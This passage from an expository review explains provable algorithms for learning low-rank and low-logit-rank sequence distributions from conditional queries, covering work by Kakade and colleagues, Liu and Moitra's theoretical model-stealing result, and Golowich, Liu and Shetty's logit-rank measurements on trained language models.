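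For noisy parity, the authors prove a fidelity of at least $(1-2\alpha)^2/2$, with two histories per basis. (The paper's discussion section misprints this as $(1-2\alpha^2)/2$.) The bound is 0.32 at $\alpha=0.1$, for any sequence length. It falls to 0.0002 at $\alpha=0.49$, because the last bit hardly depends on the secret parity. At $\alpha=0.5$ the dependence vanishes, the rank falls to one and the fidelity jumps to 1.

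The HMMs that the spectral method of Hsu and colleagues can learn also qualify. If the transition and emission matrices have full column rank, one-symbol histories form a basis, and the fidelity is at least the square of the smallest non-zero singular value of $P_{2,1}$, the table of probabilities for the first two symbols. The number of samples the spectral method needs also depends on that singular value, so both algorithms need many samples when it is very small.

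Sharan, Kakade, Liang and Valiant showed in 2017 how to learn some HMMs with more states than symbols. Their conditions imply that either the past or the future symbols are enough to distinguish the $S$ states, using blocks of length $\log_O S$ up to a constant factor. The matrices of block probabilities must not be close to singular, and no state may be too rare. Under these conditions, about $S$ histories form a basis and the fidelity is at least one over a polynomial in $S$. The fidelity condition therefore covers the main classes of HMMs that earlier algorithms could learn from random samples, as well as noisy parity, which those algorithms could not learn.

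### The algorithm

The user supplies the target error, the allowed probability of failure, the rank and the fidelity. The algorithm then works through the lengths in order. For each $t$, it does the following:

1. Draw $n$ random sequences and keep the first $t$ symbols of each as the basis $B_t$.
2. Estimate $\Sigma_t$. For every $b$ in $B_{t-1}$ and symbol $o$, also estimate $\Pr[o|b]$ and the vector $q(bo)=C_t^\top D_t^{-1}\Pr[F_t|bo]$.
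3. Compute the eigenvectors of the estimate $\widehat\Sigma_t$. Keep those with eigenvalues above $\Delta/2$, where $\Delta$ is a lower bound on the non-zero eigenvalues of the true matrix, and let $\widehat P_t$ be the projection onto them.
4. For every $bo$, choose as coefficients $\widehat\beta(bo)$ the vector $z$ that minimises $\|\widehat\Sigma_t z-\widehat q(bo)\|^2+\lambda\|z\|^2$.
5. For each symbol $o$, assemble the operator
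$$\widehat A_{o,t-1}=\widehat P_t\,\bigl[\widehat\beta(b_1o)\;\cdots\;\widehat\beta(b_no)\bigr]\,\mathrm{diag}\bigl(\widehat\Pr[o|b_1],\dots,\widehat\Pr[o|b_n]\bigr)\,\widehat P_{t-1}.$$

Step 1 replaces the search for a basis in the exact-probability algorithm. If the fidelity is high, every essential direction shows up clearly in the average over random histories, and a large enough sample closely reproduces that average. The sample usually contains many more histories than the rank requires. In noisy parity, for example, all $n$ sampled histories share just two future distributions. The extra histories help shorten the coefficient vector, which must have length at most 1 for the later error bounds. If a basis contains $k$ copies of every history, dividing each coefficient equally among the copies shortens the vector by a factor of $\sqrt k$.

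Step 3 uses a threshold to remove the false directions that noise adds to the estimated matrix. When the estimate is accurate enough, false directions have eigenvalues below $\Delta/2$ and real ones above it. Step 4 solves a noisy version of the equation $\Sigma_t\beta(bo)=q(bo)$, which the true coefficients satisfy. The penalty $\lambda\|z\|^2$ stops the regression from fitting the noise with huge coefficients that cancel each other.

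### Keeping the errors from multiplying

The learned model assigns each sequence a product of estimated operators, $\widehat A_{x_T,T-1}\cdots\widehat A_{x_1,0}$. Operators can have norms above 1, so the bound on the model's error can become very large if we replace the true operators with the estimated ones one at a time and bound each change by the norms of the matrices around it. If every norm were 1.1, the bound on a product of 200 operators would be about 190 million.

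Even if the products behaved perfectly, the errors would still add up over all sequences. There are about two million binary sequences of length 21, so an error of one in a million on each could add up to a total variation distance of 1, which would make the bound useless. A workable bound has to use the fact that most sequences have very little probability and so should have very little error.

Hsu and colleagues could do this through the hidden state. Each product of their true operators gives, after a change of coordinates, the joint probability of a history and the state that follows it, and these probabilities sum to 1 over all histories and states. A general low-rank distribution has no hidden states to sum over. Kakade and colleagues use histories instead. For every sequence $x_1,\dots,x_t$, they write the accumulated error as a combination of the true coefficient vectors of histories:

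$$\widehat A_{x_t,t-1}\cdots\widehat A_{x_1,0}-A_{x_t,t-1}\cdots A_{x_1,0}=\sum_h\gamma_h\,\beta(h)+v.$$

The weights $\gamma_h$ depend on the sequence and may be negative. The vector $v$ lies in the kernel of $C_t$, so it has no effect on the predicted future. The authors then track the total size of the weights, $G_t$, the sum of $|\gamma_h|$ over all histories and all sequences of length $t$.

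Kakade and colleagues split the error after the next symbol into three parts:

- **Old error, true operator.** Since $A_{o,t}\beta(h)=\Pr[o|h]\,\beta(ho)$, a weight $\gamma_h$ becomes $\Pr[o|h]\gamma_h$. Summed over the next symbol, its total size is unchanged. The true operator sends $v$ to zero.
- **New error, true coefficients.** The true product for a sequence is its probability times its coefficient vector. If each operator has error at most $\xi$, the new error is therefore at most $\xi$ times the probability of the sequence so far. Summed over all sequences and next symbols, this comes to at most $O\xi$.
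- **New error, old error.** This adds at most $O\xi$ times the total error already present, including the part in the kernel.

(Here an operator error of $\xi$ means that, for any unit vector, the mistake is a combination of true coefficient vectors with weights of total size at most $\xi$, plus a kernel part bounded in the same way.) Writing $K_t$ for the total size of the kernel parts, we get

$$G_t\le G_{t-1}+O\xi\,(1+G_{t-1}+K_{t-1}),\qquad K_t\le O\xi\,(1+G_{t-1}+K_{t-1}).$$

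Both totals start at zero. As long as $\xi<1/(12OT)$, the solution satisfies $G_T\le3OT\xi$. At the end of the sequence every coefficient vector is the number 1 and the kernel part is zero, so the total variation error is at most half of $G_T$. The authors state the bound as

$$\mathrm{TV}(\Pr,\widehat\Pr)\le 2OT\xi.$$

The error thus grows only linearly with the length. For binary sequences of length 21 and a target error of 0.05, operator errors of about 0.0006 suffice. This argument doesn't require hidden states or any assumption about the norms of the operators, and it seems to be the most original part of the paper. The paper uses fidelity earlier, to ensure that the learner can estimate the operators to accuracy $\xi$.

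### The guarantee and its cost

Together, these steps give Theorem 2. For any distribution of rank $r$ and fidelity $\Delta^*$, the algorithm outputs a model within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of that distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$. Its running time and number of queries are polynomial in $r$, $T$, $O$, $1/\Delta^*$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. The algorithm is efficient if the fidelity is at least one over a polynomial in the other quantities.

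The polynomial is enormous. The bound on the number of basis histories grows as $(\Delta^*)^{-8}$, which is about 9,000 for noisy parity with fidelity 0.32, before constants and logarithms. Two would be enough, and a dozen random histories would contain both parities with probability above 99.9 percent. The bound for estimating a single entry of $\Sigma_t$ contains $n^{10}$, and the bound for learning the operators contains $n^{21}$. After substituting for $n$, the authors get a total of order

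$$\frac{r^3\,O^9\,T^{11}}{\varepsilon^6\,(\Delta^*)^{119}}\,\log^2(1/\delta)$$

queries, again up to logarithms. For noisy parity with 20 input bits and a target error of 0.05, this comes to about $10^{85}$. The specialised method of querying histories with a single 1 needs 480 queries, and trying every subset means checking about a million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the general bound falls below the number of subsets only when there are more than about 330 input bits, and by then both numbers are near $10^{98}$.

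The algorithm would probably need far fewer queries than this in practice, since the proof combines successive worst-case bounds, but the paper reports no experiments. Theorem 2 proves that the learner can avoid exponential growth without knowing in advance that the distribution is a noisy parity, but it does not provide a practical method.

### Distributions with low fidelity

Some HMMs have exponentially small fidelity, and Theorem 2 gives no efficient algorithm for them. One example outputs 200 bits, the first 100 of which are fair coin flips. If those 100 bits match a secret password, the remaining 100 are all 1; otherwise they are also fair coin flips. An HMM with at most 800 states can generate this distribution by recording the position, the current bit and whether every bit so far has matched. The direction that separates the password from other histories matters for only one in $2^{100}$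 sequences, and the fidelity is at most $2^{-50}$.

Yet this distribution is trivial to learn. The uniform distribution is within total variation distance $2^{-100}$ of it, so the learner can ignore the password. The algorithm's analysis fails when fidelity is low, but the learning problem may still be easy. Kakade and colleagues say they have no evidence that low-fidelity HMMs are intractable with conditional samples, and they believe the dependence on fidelity is unnecessary.

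Finding a basis is not the main obstacle. Random histories can miss the weak directions, but the authors give another adaptation of $L^*$ that finds a basis without any assumption about fidelity. It draws random histories and uses regression on sampled futures to test whether the current basis can approximate each history's future distribution with coefficients of limited size. If not, it adds the history to the basis. Because all the future distributions lie in a space of at most $r$ dimensions, this can happen only polynomially many times. The proof assumes that every next-symbol probability is either zero or above some minimum, but the authors expect that this condition can be removed.

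They could not extend the control of errors. When some eigenvalues of $\Sigma_t$ are tiny, the learner can estimate the operators well only in the other directions. Dropping the weak directions, as in the password example, would work if what remained were still close to a low-rank distribution, much as one might approximate an HMM by another with fewer states. They did not know whether this is always true, so they left as Open Problem 1.6 whether an efficient algorithm can learn every low-rank distribution from a conditional sampling oracle. Liu and Moitra (2024) showed that one can in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*.

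## From low-rank distributions to language models

Kakade and colleagues had language models in mind when they chose the conditional sampling oracle. Developers often improve a model by asking annotators to complete prompts the model generated. If the annotators represent the population whose language the model should learn, each completion is a future drawn from $\Pr[f|h]$. Someone training a model of an environment can likewise start an expert in a chosen state and record what they do next.

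The comparison works for prompts that a person might plausibly write, but the algorithm also needs answers to prompts that a person is unlikely to write. Most of its queries join one basis history to part of a future generated after a different basis history. An annotator might have to continue a text that starts as a recipe and switches to the middle of a tenancy agreement. An HMM has a well-defined distribution over what comes next, but it is much less clear that people do, and the learner would need many independent answers to the same prompt. *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (2026) studies a related problem, learning a discrete distribution when only some conditional queries are available.

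A trained language model returns a distribution for the next token (a word or piece of a word) after any text, so it matches the oracle better than a person does. Later work mostly assumes that the learner is copying an existing model.

### Copying a model through queries

Liu and Moitra explicitly treat the unknown distribution as a proprietary model that customers can query but not inspect. They ask whether a customer can reproduce it, a task known as model stealing. Practical attacks had already recovered the last-layer weights of a production language model. Proving that an attack copies a whole modern model is far harder, so they study low-rank distributions as a simplified case.

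Their theorem removes the fidelity condition. For any distribution of rank $r$ and any $\eta$ between 0 and 1, their algorithm outputs, with probability at least $1-\eta$, a distribution within total variation distance $\eta$ of the true one. Its running time and the number of conditional samples it uses are polynomial in $r$, $O$, $T$ and $1/\eta$. The learned distribution can then generate any number of sequences without further queries to the original.

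The algorithm first simulates the exact probability oracle. As before, it estimates next-symbol probabilities from repeated queries and multiplies them, but now it stores each estimate and reuses it. The products are therefore the exact probabilities of a single distribution close to the true one. If every estimated next-symbol distribution is within total variation distance $\epsilon/T$ of the true one, the distributions over whole futures are within $\epsilon$. The nearby distribution may not have low rank, so the rest of the algorithm must tolerate small errors.

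For each length, the learner samples many histories and picks at most $r$ of them as a barycentric spanner, a basis that can express the other vectors with coefficients between $-1$ and $1$. Such a basis always exists because the vectors that span the largest volume form one. If another vector needed a coefficient of 3, swapping it in for the corresponding basis vector would triple the volume, so the original volume could not have been the largest. With noisy data, the learner allows slightly larger coefficients and a small error.

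The spanner may not be able to express a rare history, such as the password in the earlier example. Liu and Moitra count such histories towards the allowed error. They also don't need fidelity, because any bounded coefficients work if they give nearly the right distribution.

The vectors themselves have exponentially many entries, so the learner stores short versions. For a set of $k$ histories, let $D$ be the average of their future distributions. The learner draws $m$ futures $f_1,\dots,f_m$ from $D$ and stores, for each history,

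$$v_h=\left(\frac{\Pr[f_1|h]}{m\,D[f_1]},\dots,\frac{\Pr[f_m|h]}{m\,D[f_m]}\right).$$

Each ratio $\Pr[f_i|h]/D[f_i]$ is at most $k$, so polynomially many futures are enough to estimate the total variation distance between any two combinations with bounded coefficients. Dividing by $D$ is essentially the weighting that Kakade and colleagues used.

### Why the choice of projection matters

To generate a sequence, the learner draws one symbol at a time and updates its coefficients over the basis. With fixed operators, the coefficients could grow by a factor of up to $r$ at every step. The learner therefore has to replace its current estimate, $w$, with a distribution from $K$, the set of distributions that bounded coefficients can produce. The true distribution $z$ lies in or very near $K$, but the learner doesn't know where.

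Choosing the member of $K$ closest to $w$ in total variation seems natural, but it can nearly double the error. Suppose there are four possible futures, and

$$z=(0.25,\,0.25,\,0.25,\,0.25),\qquad w=(0.35,\,0.15,\,0.25,\,0.25).$$

Let $K$ be the line segment from $z$ to $(0.35,0.15,0.34,0.16)$. No point of $K$ is closer to $w$ than the far end, which is at distance 0.09, while $z$ is at distance 0.10. The learner therefore picks the far end, and its error rises from 0.10 to 0.19. By the triangle inequality, the error can at most double at each symbol, but 20 doublings would multiply it by about a million.

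Liu and Moitra instead minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_f p(f)\log\frac{p(f)}{q(f)}.$$

They choose the $z^*$ in $K$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(z^*\|w)$. Because $K$ is convex, every $z$ in $K$ then satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(z\,\|\,z^*)\le\mathrm{KL}(z\,\|\,w).$$

So the projection can't move the model away from the truth, wherever in $K$ the truth lies. In the example, $z^*$ is about $(0.308,0.192,0.302,0.198)$, and the divergence from $z$ falls from 0.044 to 0.025. (The total variation error rises slightly, from 0.10 to 0.11. This does no lasting harm, because total variation distance is never more than the square root of half the divergence.)

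Drawing another symbol doesn't increase the error on average either. The divergence between two distributions over futures equals the divergence between their distributions over the next symbol plus the average divergence between their distributions over what follows, so the average divergence after the draw can't exceed the divergence before it. The only new error at each step comes from using the short vectors in place of the full ones, so the errors add up instead of multiplying.

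To generate each symbol, the learner now has to solve a convex optimisation problem instead of just multiplying small matrices. Liu and Moitra present this as a case where extra computation at the time of use provably helps, and compare it to the approach behind OpenAI's o1, a model that did more computation before answering.

### Rank in probabilities and in logits

Language models don't have low rank in the sense used so far. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, point out that if we sample histories from a modern language model, the distributions over their futures hardly overlap. For example, a likely continuation of a football report is rarely a likely continuation of a recipe. With $n$ such histories, the matrix of $\Pr[f|h]$ has $n$ columns that share almost no non-zero rows, so its rank is about $n$, however large $n$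 is.

Copying is a simple example of the problem. Suppose a sequence consists of 20 random bits followed by the same 20 bits again. Each of the $2^{20}$ possible first halves determines a different second half, so the rank is over a million, even though a program only has to remember 20 bits.

Logarithms help. The centred logit of a next symbol $x$ after a history $h$ is

$$\ell(x|h)=\log\Pr[x|h]-\frac1O\sum_{x'}\log\Pr[x'|h].$$

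The logit matrix has a row for each history $h$ and a column for each pair of a future $f$ and a next symbol $x$, with entry $\ell(x|hf)$. Its rank is the logit rank, written $d$ here to distinguish it from $r$. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, proved that models of logit rank 21 can approximate the copying distribution arbitrarily closely.

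They also proved that a distribution over sequences of length $T$ has logit rank at most $d$ at every split exactly when a simple recurrent model can generate it. The model keeps a vector of $d$ numbers and multiplies it by a matrix that depends on the latest symbol and the position. Another matrix turns the vector into logits, and the softmax function exponentiates these and rescales the results to sum to 1, giving the next-symbol probabilities. The operator representation of a low-rank distribution is similar, but its operators must produce valid probabilities directly, while softmax turns any list of numbers into a distribution.

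Language models have part of this low-rank structure by design. The last layer multiplies an internal vector by a fixed matrix, so the logits for the next token always lie in a space whose dimension is at most the number of entries in that vector. This bound applies only to the empty future. For longer futures, the last layer alone allows the rank to grow exponentially with the length of the future, so whether the rank stays low has to be measured.

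### What the measurements found

The October 2025 paper measured five trained models: OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b, the only one that is not a transformer. The texts came from Wikipedia, scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and general web pages. The main experiments used about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from separate Wikipedia passages and joined every history to every future. The full matrix would have been too large to store, so the experiments kept only the 50 most likely tokens after each future, which still left about 500,000 columns.

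The singular values of these matrices fell roughly as a power law, with the $i$-th proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. In the version published at the ICLR conference, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026) give $\alpha\approx0.536$ for OLMo-7b, and the exponent is also slightly above one half for most of the other matrices. When the exponent is above one half, a fixed rank is enough to achieve any given relative error (measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries), however large the matrix becomes, whereas below one half the rank needed for a small error grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. Untrained OLMo-1b had an exponent of about 0.374, so the structure comes from training and not just from the architecture. Different trained models also shared many of the same linear relationships between histories.

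The exponent stayed nearly the same when the authors took smaller parts of a matrix, and they expect it to hold for the far larger matrix of all plausible texts. I put less weight on this extrapolation than on the measurements.

 

The authors note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrices grow, and 0.536 is not far above the threshold. Even if the exponent stays at 0.536, the relative error falls only as $d^{-0.036}$, so halving it requires about 200 million times the rank.

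The average KL divergence between the next-token distributions and their low-rank approximations also fell as a power law as the rank increased from 5 to 500, and it changed little with the size of the matrix. During OLMo-1b's training, this error dropped sharply early on, then rose slowly towards its final value.

### Learning from logits

Distributions with low logit rank can still be hard to learn from random samples, because they include noisy parity. The learner therefore again needs queries. Golowich and colleagues bound the logit rank of noisy parity by 2, since each history's row in the logit matrix depends only on the history's parity. With centred logits the rank is 1, because all the logits before the last bit are zero and changing the history's parity only flips the sign of the last bit's logits.

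The December 2025 paper gives the learner a stronger oracle than before. The learner submits a history and receives the logits of every possible next symbol, as some commercial interfaces allow, instead of a random future. The learner could estimate the logits from samples, but a symbol with probability one in a billion appears about once in a billion queries, and its logit may still matter. Some interfaces let the user raise the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before sampling, so that rare symbols appear often enough to measure.

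Rare symbols matter because the learner combines logits linearly. For example, two distributions over two symbols with logits $(40,0)$ and $(40,20)$ both produce the first symbol almost every time, so a million samples would probably not distinguish them. But dividing the logits by 40 gives the first symbol probability 0.73 in the first distribution and 0.62 in the second. Futures drawn at random in advance, which were enough for Liu and Moitra, can therefore miss differences that a later combination magnifies.

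Golowich and colleagues let the learner find the futures it needs as it goes along:

1. For each length, keep a list of test futures. Sample many histories and choose a barycentric spanner for their logits on those futures.
2. Draw sequences from the model being copied. For each one, compute coefficients over the spanners that reproduce the logits on all the test futures.
3. Check the resulting predictions on other futures taken from the sampled sequences. If a logit is off by more than a set tolerance, add the future that exposed the error to the list and start again.
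4. When every check passes, stop and use the same calculation to generate new sequences.

As in $L^*$, a failed prediction reveals a new direction. The space has only $d$ dimensions, so this can happen at most about $d$ times for each length, up to logarithmic factors.

The coefficients could still grow exponentially along the sequence. Projecting in KL divergence no longer works, because turning logits into probabilities makes the problem non-convex. The learner instead solves a linear program, which finds numbers satisfying a set of linear equations and inequalities. The program computes the coefficients for every position so far at once, requires neighbouring positions to agree on the test futures, and keeps the size of every coefficient below a constant. Because no step multiplies the previous step's coefficients, they can't build up, and the error in the predicted logits grows by at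 most the tolerance at each symbol.

If the logit rank is exactly $d$ and the oracle is accurate enough, the learner reaches total variation error $\varepsilon$ with on the order of

$$\frac{T^{13}d^4O}{\varepsilon^4}$$

queries, up to logarithms. For noisy parity with 20 input bits and an error of 0.05, this is about $5\times10^{22}$, compared with $10^{85}$ for the fidelity-based bound. It is still far too many to run, and the oracle is stronger.

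### From the theorem to real models

Real models have only approximately low logit rank, so the theorem also has to cover distributions whose logits are close to a low-rank matrix on average. But a learner may query very improbable texts, and a small average error doesn't limit the error on those. Golowich and colleagues could not rule out this problem for Liu and Moitra's algorithm, which might query some sequences exponentially more often than the model would generate them. Their own algorithm queries only the beginning of one sampled text, followed by an arbitrary symbol and a passage from another sampled text. These combinations are still unnatural, but they are close to the spliced texts in the measurements.

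To test the assumption, they measured the average absolute error of low-rank approximations to the logits of OLMo2-1b, using 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of 1 to 20 tokens. The error fell roughly as $d^{-0.1}$, where $d$ is the rank. At that rate, halving the error requires about 1,000 times the rank, and going from rank 5 to rank 500 reduces it by only 37 percent.

The theorem requires the error to be below $d^{-9.5}$, before counting the factors for length and vocabulary. Raising the rank therefore widens the gap, because the required error shrinks much faster than the measured error. With 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and rank 500, the full condition requires an average logit error below about $10^{-86}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't represent logits that precisely. The authors acknowledge the gap in the exponent, but describe the result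 as the first end-to-end learning guarantee for a class that plausibly captures modern language models. The class has the right general form, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the model they measured.

They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a small language model trained on children's stories, and obtained a model of rank 4,000. The resulting model writes mostly grammatical English that doesn't always make sense. One story about a baby bear continues, "He was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper". Although the model is simple in form, writing it as a recurrent model would require a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix for each token, and each matrix would have twice as many entries as TinyStories-8M has parameters.

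Commercial distillation in 2026 starts from the same kind of access. A developer sends prompts to a strong model and trains another, usually smaller, model on the responses. But the developer typically trains a neural network on sampled responses to ordinary prompts, without a basis of histories or a proof of how close the copy will be.
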